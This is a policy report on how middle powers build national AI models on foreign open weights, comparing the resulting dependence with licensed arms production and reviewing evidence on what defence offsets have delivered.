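# Dependence and Control When Middle Powers Build Sovereign AI on Foreign Models

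## What it means to build a national model on foreign weights

Many governments outside the United States and China now sponsor AI models of their own, and most start from a model that a foreign company has published. They download it, train it further on text in the national language, and use it in ministries, schools and firms. This is part of a wider policy usually called sovereign AI, in which governments back efforts to bring AI infrastructure, models or data under national control. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists 184 such projects in its index, *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. Many of the sponsors are middle powers, states with substantial resources and influence that do not lead in AI.

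It is unclear how much control a state gets by building its national model on foreign weights. States have made a similar bargain over weapons for decades, producing foreign designs at home under license because developing their own would cost too much. National AI models are only a few years old, but the arms deals go back far enough to show how suppliers responded when buyers later wanted parts, upgrades or permission to export.

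### Weights, and three degrees of openness

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment of a word should come next. Its core is a neural network, which consists of many layers of connected computing units. The weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection. A mid-sized model has billions of weights, but they fit in a set of files, and anyone with the files and suitable computers can run the model.

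Developers set a model's weights in two main stages, pretraining and fine-tuning. In pretraining, they run an enormous quantity of text through the network, and each time it predicts badly an algorithm shifts the weights slightly towards a better prediction. This takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Fine-tuning needs less computing power but a great deal of human labour. Developers train the network on examples of the behaviour they want, such as good answers to questions, or reward it for answers that people rate highly. Engineers call the product of pretraining a base model, but in discussions of national models the term usually means the existing model from which a team begins, whether or not its publisher has already fine-tuned it.

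Companies differ in how much of a model they release. A closed model's weights stay on the company's servers, and people use the model over the internet, through either a chat page or an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send queries and receive answers. The company receives every query and can change or withdraw the model at any time. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, usually without the training data and sometimes under a licence that restricts their use. The publisher cannot recall copies that have been downloaded. Google offers its Gemini models only remotely but publishes the weights of its Gemma models for download.

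People often call models like Gemma "open-source", but the term fits better when the developer has released everything. Portugal did so with Amália, a model for European Portuguese. The Next Web's *Portugal open-sources Amália, its first national AI model* reported that the model, its training data and its source code are all free to take and build on. Switzerland's Apertus is also fully open. A team with the data and code can inspect what went into a model and repeat the training with changes, while a team with only the weights has to continue from where the publisher stopped.

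### Adaptation

Adaptation means continuing from that point, and Slovenia provides a simple case. Publicly funded researchers there used Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 to build a model that handles Slovene well. Finding enough text was the hard part because Slovene has relatively few speakers. Citizens donated their own writing through a website, and the national library, the media house Dnevnik and the Slovenian Press Agency contributed more (University of Ljubljana, 2026). The researchers then continued Gemma's pretraining on this material, along with translated and machine-generated Slovene. For a version with 12 billion weights, they used 140 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Slovene, English and neighbouring languages. They then fine-tuned the model on instructions and compared it with other open and commercial models. The resulting model, GaMS, is free to download, and four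 Slovenian companies have already adapted it further. One of them, Better, trained it on medical texts and clinical instructions for a hospital application. The hospital's software therefore uses weights that Google, a university and a local firm trained in turn.

Some teams fine-tune a foreign model without first pretraining it further. The National Library of Norway (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 to produce Borealis, a family of Norwegian assistants in five sizes, and expects larger gains only after it pretrains on newspaper text that it has a right to use. Fine-tuning costs little because nearly all the model's knowledge still comes from the foreign developer's training.

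### Licensed production and offsets

The arms trade has a similar arrangement called licensed production, in which a country makes a foreign-designed weapon at home with the designer's permission and under its conditions. These conditions commonly limit how many weapons the factory may build and who may buy them. Suppose a country orders a hundred fighter aircraft from an American manufacturer. The first twenty arrive finished. For the rest, the manufacturer provides drawings, tooling and training, and a factory in the buying country assembles the aircraft, while the engines and radar still come from abroad. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (2011), the Commerce Department agency that monitors such deals, uses "licensed production" more narrowly, for commercial arrangements that mostly cover a part or component. It calls arrangements between governments "co-production", but the ordinary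 sense of licensed production includes both.

The local assembly line may also be an offset, a benefit that the buying government demands for its economy as a condition of the purchase. Work on the aircraft itself is a direct offset. If the manufacturer instead invests in an unrelated business in the buyer's country, or buys its goods, the offset is indirect. The parties set the total obligation as a percentage of the contract, and the buyer can credit some benefits at more than they cost. In the bureau's example, a $1 million sale with a 120 percent obligation leaves the seller owing $1.2 million. If the buyer badly wants a certain technology, it may apply a multiplier of six, and the seller can then meet the whole obligation by transferring technology worth $200,000. Headline offset figures can therefore be much higher than the value of what a country received.

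Downloading a model is more like licensed production than an offset. The government gets a working foreign design and the means to modify it, under terms the designer wrote. But because the government has bought nothing, it has no contract under which it could demand training, documentation or a promise of later versions.

### Four kinds of control

A study of five countries' strategies by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that policymakers lack terms for "partial sovereignty", even though every country's AI is in practice a mixture of its own work and other people's. It helps to split control into four abilities that a state can have or lack independently. The test for each is whether the state can act without the supplier's consent.

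| Control over | The ability to | What a minister could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Use | operate the system | If the supplier told us to stop tomorrow, could we carry on? |
| Change | alter the system | Can our own engineers modify it without asking anyone? |
| Renewal | replace it with an equally current one | When this version falls behind, can we get a better one if the supplier refuses? |
| Transfer | pass it to others | Can we give or sell it to an ally, or to our own companies? |

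A country that owns foreign-built fighter aircraft can count on using them only for a while. Its air force can still fly right after a dispute with the supplier, but engines wear out and the spare parts come from abroad. The country may be unable to change the aircraft if the manufacturer did not share the software code, and it will normally need the supplier's agreement to resell them.

A downloaded model looks much better on the first two counts. Its weights do not wear out, and no one abroad can switch them off. They need chips to run, usually American ones, so the dependence moves to the hardware. Any team with the skill and the computers can change the model, as Slovenia's example shows, although a team without the original data cannot undo everything the first developer did. Whether the model can be transferred depends on the licence. Norway's library, for instance, publishes the open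 versions of Borealis under Google's Gemma licence, not under its own terms.

A country that builds on foreign weights is in its weakest position when it needs a newer base model, and policy discussions often leave this out. CNAS reports that most countries think of sovereignty over a model as the ability to "run, modify, and govern" it at home. That definition does not cover how to replace a two-year-old base model if its publisher has decided not to release a successor, or to release one only through an API.

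Ukraine's chief AI officer, Roman Kyslyi, has a reasonable reply to this worry. Ukraine is building its national model on Gemma, but Kyslyi told Reuters that a model is "essentially a commodity" and that Ukraine will work with any provider whose technology it can run on its own servers. *Ukraine to pick AI models operated without provider control, official says* (Marchandon and Lo Nostro, 2026) reported that the digital ministry also compared models from Mistral, a French company, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS before choosing Gemma. If one publisher stops releasing weights, the team can train another base model on its Ukrainian texts, as long as several companies keep publishing good weights. The same Reuters report noted that Chinese authorities were considering curbs on the top models from Chinese companies, which dominate the open-weight market.

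### Why governments want their own models

National projects most readily cite language as their motive. Developers train most large models on predominantly English text, so the models perform worse in other languages. *EstLLM* (Dorkin, Purason and colleagues, 2026) tries to fix this for Estonian through continued pretraining. Some projects also have cultural and political motives. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites Taiwan's TAIDE model, which its sponsors wanted partly as a counterweight to Chinese models that must conform to "core socialist" values. For these purposes, control over changes to the model is nearly sufficient, so a ministry that only wants good Slovene can use a foreign base.

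Data protection requires control over use. A government that sends its citizens' questions to a foreign server has to trust both the company that runs it and the law that company obeys. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel US-headquartered companies to hand over data they store abroad, and Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) records growing concern about the law even among US allies. In November 2025 a Canadian government white paper warned that such foreign legal claims put the country's data sovereignty at risk. In Ukraine, the assistant in the government services app Diia still runs on Gemini. Officials remove personal data from queries before sending them because, in Kyslyi's words, they "don't control those models".

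The fear of a cut-off was largely hypothetical until the summer of 2026. On 12 June, citing national security, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to suspend access to its two most powerful systems, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own non-citizen staff. Anthropic could not check nationality inside shared cloud systems, so it disabled both models worldwide (The Next Web, 2026). Its less powerful models stayed available. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time Washington had in effect used the "kill switch" that some Europeans had long talked about. Kyslyi said the order had reinforced Ukraine's preference for models on its own servers. The order covered only closed models, so a ministry running a downloaded model would have been unaffected.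 This is a strong argument for open weights as far as use goes, but it has no bearing on renewal.

The other usual motives are industry and defence. Governments do not want their countries only to consume foreign AI while the valuable firms and jobs gather elsewhere, which is why Slovenia's project included the four companies from the outset. In defence, they worry about leaks and interference, because an army that analyses its data on a foreign company's cloud exposes the data and depends on the connection. Ukraine intends its national model for the military as well as for public services and business. Tanner and colleagues add a less obvious motive, the hope that a country with its own AI will have more say in negotiating international rules. They also caution that talk of sovereignty can disguise protectionism or tighter state control over what citizens read.

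### Why most do not start from scratch

A government that wanted all four kinds of control might train its own model from random starting weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars in computing power, data and specialised staff. Few states have the computers to train one, since about 90 percent of the computing power for the most advanced AI is in the United States and China. Continuing to train someone else's model costs a small fraction of what training from scratch does, and gives a ministry something useful within a year or two. CNAS wrote in *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) that most countries recognise that building a competitive model from scratch is "unrealistic".

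Some countries, including Switzerland, do it anyway, and CNAS finds that they do so because they worry that foreign providers may cut them off. Every model of this kind lags far behind the best, and building one does not free a country from suppliers altogether. Tanner and colleagues argue that no more than a handful of countries could ever control every layer of AI, from minerals and energy through chips to models. Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to both of their publishers, the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, which is a reason to read them with some care, but their point is hard to dispute on chips. NVIDIA, an American company, supplies the processors for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index. Ukraine's model is built on Google's Gemma and was also to do its initial training on Google's computers, StratNews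 Global reported in *Ukraine Develops National AI Model on Google's Gemma Framework*, although the project was meant to reduce reliance on foreign technology.

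## Theory: when dependence gives a supplier power

Ukraine depends on Google for its base model, but that alone does not give Google or the American government power over Ukraine. Many buyers rely on a foreign supplier for decades and are never threatened, or ignore a threat because they can buy elsewhere. Political economists have tried since the 1940s to explain when dependence gives a supplier power. They mostly had oil, farm goods and bank transfers in mind, but their answers also apply to AI models, with a few exceptions.

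### Trade as a source of power

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the basic account in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Trade strengthens a state by bringing in goods it needs for war, which Hirschman called the supply effect. It also gives the state's trading partners something to lose, so the state can pressure them by threatening to stop trading, which he called the influence effect. The influence effect grows with the partner's gain from the trade and the difficulty of finding another customer or supplier, and it is strongest when the partner would lose much more than the state. In the 1930s Germany took a large share of the exports of Bulgaria and its neighbours, while those countries made up a small part of Germany's trade, so a break would have hurt them far more than Germany. Economists ignored the book when it came out, according to Eichengreen, but have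 returned to it with the revival of geoeconomics, the study of how states use trade for strategic ends.

In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguish a country's sensitivity, the harm an outside shock does before the country changes its policies, from its vulnerability, the harm that continues after it has adjusted as well as it can. Two countries that import the same share of their oil are equally sensitive to an embargo, but if only one of them can open domestic wells at moderate cost, the other is much more vulnerable. Vulnerability matters more for power, because a government can endure a temporary loss.

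### Leverage in numbers

Suppose a country's ministries use a closed model that company A runs on its own servers, and that the service is worth €100 million a year to the country after fees. If A cuts the country off, the ministries fall back on a small domestic model worth €40 million a year. The cut-off therefore costs €60 million a year, and that is the most the government should be willing to concede each year to avoid it. In general:

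leverage = V − max(Sᵢ − cᵢ)

V is the annual value of the current arrangement, Sᵢ is the annual value of substitute i, and cᵢ is the annual cost of switching to it. The buyer picks the substitute that leaves it best off.

Now suppose that company B offers a model that would be worth €90 million a year to the country, and that adapting the ministries' software to it would cost €10 million a year. The best substitute is now worth €80 million a year, so A's leverage falls from €60 million to €20 million. This happens even if the country buys nothing from B, as long as B's model is available and A knows it.

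Sensitivity matters if the move takes time. If the ministries need three months to switch to B, they lose €60 million a year for those three months and €20 million a year afterwards, a total of €30 million over the first year. A government that had prepared the move in advance would lose €20 million.

The formula leaves out what A would lose by cutting off supply. If A earned much of its revenue in this country, its threat would not be credible, however large the buyer's loss. This is Hirschman's point about lopsided dependence.

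Suppose instead that A had published its model's weights and the country had downloaded them. A could no longer take away the €100 million, but it could stop publishing new versions. Suppose also that A's later versions would have been worth €115 million in the second year and €130 million in the third. B publishes weights too, and its models are always worth €10 million less than A's. The moving cost is the same as before.

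| Year | A's newest version | Copy the country holds | B's newest version, less moving cost | Loss if B does not exist | Loss if B exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 115 | 100 | 95 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 | 130 | 100 | 110 | 30 | 20 |

(Figures in millions of euros a year.)

At first A has no leverage. It gains some as the copy ages, but from the third year B's existence limits how much. How fast A gains leverage depends entirely on how fast newer models become more useful, and the numbers here are arbitrary.

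A publisher would also find it hard to use this leverage against one country. An arms manufacturer can refuse parts to one air force while supplying the rest, but a company that posts weights for anyone to download cannot easily keep them from a single country. To withhold the next version from Ukraine, it would have to withhold it from nearly everyone. Deliberate coercion through open weights therefore looks unlikely. A publisher may still stop releasing weights for commercial reasons, and the country would then suffer the same loss with nobody to bargain with.

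### The governments behind the suppliers

Hirschman, Keohane and Nye mostly considered pairs of countries. Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that this misses the power that comes from a network's shape. Banks send international payment messages through SWIFT largely because other banks already do. Newcomers to a network tend to connect to whoever has the most connections, and the firms at the centre learn faster, so a few hubs end up handling most of the traffic. Keohane and Nye expected such imbalances to shrink as other hubs emerged, but Farrell and Newman think they last.

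A state with legal authority over a network hub can read what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out of it, the chokepoint effect. They call using a network this way weaponized interdependence, which Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. To use a hub in either way, the state needs suitable domestic laws and agencies as well as authority over the hub. The United States and its allies could do both with financial messages. With the internet, Washington could require companies to hand over data, but it lacked the institutions to demand the exclusion of whole countries.

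Closed AI models fit this account well. The CLOUD Act lets Washington demand data that American providers hold, and Washington used the chokepoint in its June 2026 order to Anthropic. Neither effect applies to a downloaded model.

The supply of new base models is harder to classify. Farrell and Newman exempt goods that have many suppliers and need no network infrastructure, and Kyslyi describes models as a commodity, which would put them roughly in that class. Kyslyi has a case if suppliers are counted by company, but those companies fall under far fewer governments. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026), Chinese models recently made up 50 to 60 percent of new open-model adoption and American ones 25 to 30 percent.

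If A and B in the invented example are both American and Washington orders both to stop serving the country, B is no longer a substitute. The ministries fall back on their domestic model and again lose €60 million, even though neither company acting alone could cause a loss of more than €20 million. A second supplier protects a country against the first supplier's government only if it answers to a different government.

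### Ties that run both ways

Besides limiting its own loss, the buyer can try to raise the supplier's by making something the supplier needs. Spindel (2024), in *Defense offsets and political leverage*, argues that this is why governments keep demanding offsets that economists consider wasteful. In a direct offset, the buyer makes a component and sells it back to the manufacturer, so each side depends on the other. Spindel's example is the Lynx helicopter. South Korea made engines that the British manufacturer installed in aircraft for South Korea and other customers. South Korea could in principle have threatened to stop supplying the engines, but it had to be careful about looking unreliable because it had its own sales to lose.

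In an indirect offset, the manufacturer might pay for a university programme in the buyer's country. The buyer then relies on the manufacturer for both weapons and the programme, while the manufacturer relies on the buyer for nothing new. Spindel concludes that such deals keep buyers on the edge of the arms network. Direct offsets could bring buyers closer to the centre, but only countries that already have advanced industry can carry them out. Spindel finds that neither India nor Malaysia has gained political power from its offsets.

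The argument is plausible, but Spindel's evidence for it is thin. The Korean threat is hypothetical. Spindel's clearest case of a state using the parts it supplies as leverage is Germany. After the journalist Jamal Khashoggi was murdered in 2018, Germany's arms embargo on Saudi Arabia held up British sales of the Typhoon fighter because the aircraft contains German components. But Germany had that leverage because it was one of the four countries that built the Typhoon together, not because of an offset.

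An adapted model resembles a direct offset in that local engineers work on the product itself, but the dependence is one-way, as in an indirect offset. Slovenia's GaMS goes to Slovenian firms and a hospital, and Google does not need it to make the next Gemma. Publishers do benefit from adoption. The Tony Blair Institute thinks Washington and Beijing both see open models as a way to tie other countries to their hardware and standards. But that benefit comes from hundreds of adopters, and losing one would barely reduce it.

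Good text in a small language is probably the closest equivalent a middle power has to the Korean engine. Iceland traded language data for access to OpenAI's models, according to *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026). But data, like weights, gives a supplier only weak leverage, because the supplier cannot recall a copy it has delivered. Iceland can withhold only the data it collects later.

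### Where weights differ from weapons

The comparison with licensed weapons breaks down on several points, nearly all of which concern use. On renewal it holds up much better.

| | Weapon made under licence | Downloaded weights | Control affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Each unit needs materials, tooling and usually permission | Copies are exact and nearly free | Use, transfer |
| Wear | Engines and airframes wear out | None | Use |
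| Spare parts | Often come from the supplier | None needed | Use |
| Recall | Supplier can end support | Publisher cannot reach a downloaded copy | Use |
| New versions | Supplier decides who gets upgrades | Publisher decides whether to release a successor | Renewal |
| Know-how | A factory may learn to build without learning to design | A team may learn to adapt without learning to pretrain from scratch | Change, renewal |
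| Imported hardware | Engines, radar | Chips, mostly American | Use, renewal |

The largest difference between model weights and licensed manufacturing is that weights can be copied for little more than the cost of the disks. A country with one licensed assembly line has a single place where a supplier can apply pressure, whereas a country with the weights can keep copies in every ministry and in a vault. It may still lack the legal right to pass copies on.

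Know-how is the similarity that people most easily overlook. The World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty* gives the example of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, which is building factories in Arizona. By the time all of them are running, they will be a generation behind the company's plants in Taiwan. The article's explanation is that a country can move factories but not "the learning curves". Model weights are similar. They result from a long series of decisions about data, network design and training, but a team that downloads them does not learn how the publisher made those decisions or how to make the next ones. Slovenia's researchers learned a great deal about collecting and cleaning Slovene text and about continued pretraining, but not how to make a model like Gemma.

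Model weights need no spare parts, but the chips that run them fail and go out of date, and export rules can slow or stop replacements. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Kazakhstan waited a long time for its first supercomputer because of American controls on NVIDIA chips. Even so, no one can take back chips already in a country's own building, so a ministry with its own servers would probably have years before a ban on new chips stopped its model from running.

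A model that began as domestic can also become dependent on foreign suppliers. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, warn that continuous updates, further training on user feedback and connections to outside services may each introduce foreign elements. Similarly, in weapons programmes, a locally designed aircraft may receive an imported radar at its first upgrade.

### Four positions on sovereign AI

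Leaving aside the objection that sovereign AI harms international cooperation, the main positions differ over which of these dependencies matter.

The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former British prime minister, argues that most of the value of AI will come from deploying and adapting it, so a government should build on open models and not spend scarce money training its own. It says national models made from scratch quickly become obsolete. In the foreword to the institute's paper, Oleksandr Bornyakov, then Ukraine's acting digital minister, writes that "sovereignty means owning the adaptation layer". The institute thinks a country needs more than a downloaded model. It also wants public data sets, shared software tools, and government purchasing that avoids reliance on one vendor, and it warns that a country can become tied to one family of models or to the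 chips and cloud services that suit those models.

If the institute is right, countries that spend on adaptation should get more useful systems than countries that spend on training, and a team that loses its base model should be able to switch to another at modest cost. The institute cites Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, as proof that the tools around a model create much of its value. That example is of limited help because Anthropic owns both the tools and the model. In June 2026, a foreign firm that had built its own tools around Anthropic's strongest models lost access to those models, though it still had its tools.

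Meinhardt and colleagues at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) studied the products that companies market as sovereign. They counted 25 countries with NVIDIA "AI factories", data centres that the company designs as a package, and 18 national initiatives under the OpenAI for Countries programme. They found that these products give governments more control over where data is stored and who operates the machines, but often rearrange dependence on American companies without removing it. They found that the products sometimes deepen it, because a government that builds everything around NVIDIA would have to rewrite a lot of software to switch suppliers. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their European services, a tacit admission that such an order could come. HAI receives money from NVIDIA, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, so its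 criticism of them is more credible than its advice to accept some dependence on them.

Meinhardt and colleagues are more favourable to open weights. They say that open models reduce dependence at the model level, but that countries still need foreign chips and cloud services. If so, the next serious cut-off should hurt national projects by limiting their computing power, while leaving the weights unaffected.

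A larger group regards managed interdependence as the realistic goal. Chatham House says that complete autonomy is unattainable and that middle powers should choose where to specialise, align with a larger power, share resources or hedge between suppliers. It considers reliance on foreign open models "significantly better" than reliance on closed ones, though possibly still a form of dependence. The Brookings paper by Tanner and colleagues takes a similar view. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026) distinguishes "maker" dependence, where a government negotiates joint development or technology transfer, from "taker" dependence, where it adopts a foreign system whole and can do little to change or inspect it. Ukraine and Slovenia fall between the two, since they can change the model but did not negotiate anything.

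The trouble with managed interdependence is that almost any arrangement could count as an example of it. Singh and Sengupta, who work at the consulting firm Accenture, try to make it exact. In their model a government chooses how much to spend on data, computing, models and national norms, and how open to be to foreign technology, on a scale O from 0 to 1. It maximises

W = αS + (1 − α) g ln(1 + kO) − λpO

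where S is a score for sovereignty, α is the weight the government gives to it, g and k set the benefits of openness, p is the cost of exposure to foreigners and λ is how much the government minds that cost. The logarithm means that each extra step of openness brings less than the one before. Setting the marginal benefit equal to the marginal cost gives

O = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k

With invented values of α = 0.5, g = 1, k = 4, λ = 1 and p = 0.5, the best level of openness is 0.75. If the penalty for exposure doubles, it falls to 0.25. The formula matches the intuition that countries should open up less as suppliers become less trustworthy. But the sovereignty score S depends only on spending, so building on a foreign model never lowers it, and p alone has to represent all the risk. A government would have to estimate p for itself, and most of the disagreement is about how large it is.

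The World Economic Forum's article makes a testable argument that power comes from being indispensable. Its example is ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips. If this is right, the Netherlands should get better treatment from AI suppliers than a richer country that sells them nothing they need. Spindel's theory of direct offsets leads to the same prediction.

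The strictest position is that only a model trained from scratch is safe from a cut-off. Switzerland and the other governments that pay for such models act at least partly on this view. On this view, if foreign companies stopped publishing weights, countries that rely on adapting foreign models would be stuck with the last version released, while countries with their own training teams could keep producing new models, even if worse ones. Training from scratch does not, however, protect a country from losing access to imported chips. The Tony Blair Institute also objects that a model far behind the best is of little use, and that a country without access to the best systems grows dependent on countries that have it.

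That objection leaves out a mediocre model's value as a fallback. In the invented example, raising the domestic model's value from €40 million to €60 million a year cuts A's leverage from €60 million to €40 million when A is the only foreign supplier, even if no ministry ever uses the domestic model. When B, worth €80 million, is also available, the same improvement makes no difference because the ministries would switch to B if they lost A. Training from scratch is therefore insurance against losing all the good foreign models at once. How much a government should pay for it depends on how likely that loss is. The chance is not negligible, since most open models come from two countries, one of which is already considering curbs on its companies' best models.

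## Reviews and statistics: what arms offsets delivered

Governments that adapt foreign models usually hope to gain people who can build models, as well as a working system. Governments that buy weapons have bargained for similar expertise for decades, and offsets are the part of those deals with the most data. Most economists who have studied the data think that buyers paid a lot and learned little. They are probably right, although the evidence is thinner than their conclusions suggest.

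### How $20 of technology counts as $100

Multipliers can shrink what an obligation delivers. In a simple example from Spindel, a country that buys a weapon for $100 asks for offsets of 100 percent and multiplies the credit for technology by five, so the seller owes nothing more once it has handed over technology worth $20. If every benefit earns the same multiplier, then

real value delivered = price × obligation rate ÷ multiplier

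A country that advertises offsets of 100 percent but applies multipliers may receive 20 percent, while one that asks for 40 percent without multipliers receives twice as much.

Spindel reports multipliers of up to twenty, with the highest usually going to technology. *Defense Industry Offsets* (Hobbs, 2025), a doctoral thesis on American policy, also records multipliers below one, such as 0.1 in Norway. Governments use these to discourage benefits they do not much want. Some governments let a seller save surplus credits for its next contract or sell them to another arms company, which can use them to meet part of its own obligation.

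A multiplier can be legitimate. Technical drawings cost the seller almost nothing to copy but might take the buyer years to recreate, so a buyer can reasonably value them at more than the seller's cost. The credits become misleading when officials add them up and present the total as money that came into the country.

### The American figures

The United States has the best statistics because its law requires arms companies to report their offsets to the Commerce Department. Using that department's data, Spindel finds that American firms took on $111.4 billion in offset obligations between 2000 and 2021, an average of 64 percent of the contract price. The rate varies widely from year to year. It was 125 percent in 2003 and 39 percent in 2015, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Offsets in Defense Trade* (2016).

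The bureau also records what firms did to meet their obligations. Between 1993 and 2015, firms completed 14,700 transactions with an actual value of $75.6 billion, for which buyers gave them $88.8 billion in credit. Credits exceeded actual value by about 18 percent, far less than the fivefold gap in Spindel's example. In 2015, only 43 of 651 transactions had a multiplier above one. Large multipliers appear to be more common in offset rules than in the deals that American firms report.

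The kind of benefit matters more. Purchases, in which the seller buys goods from the customer's country, made up 39 percent of the actual value of offsets between 1993 and 2015, and indirect offsets of all kinds made up 59 percent. An order for local goods brings income, but a factory that already makes those goods learns little from selling more of them.

The newest report on the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Offsets in Defense Trade* page dates from May 2024 and, according to Hobbs, covers data up to 2022. The bureau still collects the data, and its *Reporting for Calendar Year 2025 on Offsets Agreements* (2026) gave firms until 15 June 2026 to submit their latest figures.

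The data may also be incomplete. In *Blissfully Blind*, a study for the anti-corruption group Transparency International, Goodman (2024) argues that the Commerce Department does not collect all the agreements. Goodman estimates that American companies took on between $36.5 billion and $52.4 billion of obligations in the 2021 and 2022 fiscal years under just one US arms sales programme. According to Spindel, companies reported $1.41 billion of new agreements for 2021. The gap is too large to be explained entirely by Goodman's figure being an estimate and covering two years.

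### Higher prices, little technology

The economists Jurgen Brauer and Paul Dunne reviewed the research on offsets in *Arms Trade Offsets and Development* (2005) and found virtually no case in which offsets had clearly benefited a country's economic development. Their second review, *Arms Trade Offsets* (2009), reached much the same conclusion. Offset deals generally cost more than buying the same weapons off the shelf, create few new or lasting jobs and, "with very few exceptions", bring no significant transfer of technology, even to the buyer's arms industry.

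A company that owes offsets can add their cost to the price of the weapon, so the extra cost is not surprising. Goodman says the purchasing government pays. Hobbs adds that the combined package often costs more than buying the weapon and the offset project separately. One of Hobbs's examples is a shrimp farm that came with a ground-based radar. Another supplier could probably have provided the farm for less than a radar manufacturer. Overcharging is hard to prove. In 2017 Austria's defence ministry accused the makers of the Eurofighter of illegally adding 10 percent to the price to cover offsets. The companies denied it, and an Austrian court threw out the case in 2020.

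Malaysia is an example of how little technology offsets can transfer. It requires offsets worth 100 percent of any contract above $15.8 million, and has steered them towards green technology, health care and university places. Spindel cites a 2009 study by Balakrishnan and Matthews, which found that nearly 40 percent of the Malaysian firms that received offsets still relied on foreign technology, components, parts and machinery. Spindel treats this as a sign of failure, but the figure is hard to interpret. It could equally mean that some 60 percent of the firms did not depend on foreign inputs in this way, and many successful manufacturers import their machinery. The study's more informative finding is that most projects involved low-level "metal-bashing" or making parts to someone else's drawings, which teaches a firm to follow a design but not to produce one.

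India has tried harder to get defence work. From 2005 it required offsets of 30 percent on contracts above $45 million, and from 2011 it used multipliers to encourage technology transfer. It raised the threshold to $305 million in 2016, after officials had struggled to monitor so many projects, and its 2020 rules excluded civil infrastructure. India was the world's largest arms importer in 2013–2017 and again in 2019–2023, which gave it plenty of bargaining power, but it has not become one of the top 25 arms exporters. Spindel argues that foreign companies doubted Indian factories could do advanced work, and so did not give them work that might have taught them how. An American offer to build whole F-16 fighters in India had shrunk by March 2023 to a memorandum about 29 sets of wings.

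A buyer's ambitions may matter as much as its starting point. *An Analysis of Second-Tier Arms Producing Countries Offset Policies* (Confer, 2008), a US Air Force master's thesis, examined industrial countries with arms industries smaller than those of the leading producers, including Brazil, Turkey, South Korea and Sweden. It found that countries using offsets to build a self-sufficient arms industry rarely succeeded, while those using them to become niche suppliers in the world market succeeded. This fits Spindel's finding, because a niche supplier makes something that foreign manufacturers want.

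Confer's result is uncertain for two reasons. A country can become a niche supplier more easily if its firms are already good at something, so the firms' earlier strength may explain both the choice of strategy and its success. Confer's trade data also end in 2006, which may be too early to show how some of these industries turned out. Spindel now counts South Korea among the ten largest arms exporters.

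### South Africa's scorecard

South Africa has the most detailed public record of what sellers delivered. In 1999 it bought fighter and trainer aircraft, helicopters, submarines and corvettes, which eventually cost roughly $6–7 billion. When critics asked why a country with such poverty needed them, the government answered that the offsets would generate more than $10 billion of economic activity and 65,000 jobs. Offsets also counted for a third of each bidder's score, and some bidders won their contracts because of them.

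Officials later told a commission of inquiry that all the major contractors had substantially met their obligations. In *Offsets in practice*, Holden (2020) compared the credits for civilian investment with the money invested, using trade department files that became available through the inquiry.

| Contractor | Actual investment | Investment credits | Credits per unit invested |
|---|---|---|---|
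| BAE/Saab (aircraft) | $225m | $2,012m | 8.9 |
| Thales (corvettes' combat systems) | $140m | $199m | 1.4 |
| Agusta (helicopters) | $71m | $185m | 2.6 |
| German Frigate Consortium (corvettes) | €44m | €517m | 11.6 |
| German Submarine Consortium | €60m | €961m | 16.1 |

Altogether the companies invested about $435 million and €104 million, and received investment credits of $2.39 billion and €1.47 billion. Holden also gives much larger ratios, 19 for the dollar contracts and 50 for the euro contracts, but these also count credits for sales. Some of those sales probably took place, so the ratios in the table are fairer.

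The original contracts gave one dollar of credit for each dollar invested. Soon after the signing, the trade minister, Alec Erwin, allowed multipliers, which gave companies more credit than they had invested. Officials also began to offer "package deals" in which a company received its credits in advance and kept them even if the project failed. Saab put $6.6 million into a loss-making state aircraft company and received $1.7 billion in credits, of which $600 million counted as investment. The aircraft company did not become profitable, and Saab's agreement to turn it around ended after three years. Seven failed projects, including this one, earned just under $3 billion in credits, about 35 percent of the dollar total.

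Erwin made a serious defence to the inquiry, arguing that if the government insisted on full value, the sellers would recover the money by raising their prices over the equipment's life. Holden takes this as an admission of the buyer's weakness. A supplier that expects to maintain a fleet for decades has many chances to take back what it gave up at signing, so update dependence can undo an offset that looked generous on paper.

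Holden is a longtime critic of the deal, but his figures come from officials who had a strong incentive to make them look good. More importantly for this report, the figures cover only civilian investment. Local contractors made parts of the weapons under a separate programme, and the figures do not measure what those contractors learned.

### Where offsets worked

Some buyers did gain skills. Hobbs writes that the aircraft manufacturers Embraer of Brazil and Alenia Aermacchi of Italy gained manufacturing and technical expertise through offsets and went on to compete with the world's leading companies. Britain required direct offsets in the early 2000s, and companies such as Boeing and Airbus placed work there. According to Spindel, Britain could drop the formal requirement in 2012 because moving the work elsewhere would have cost the companies more than staying.

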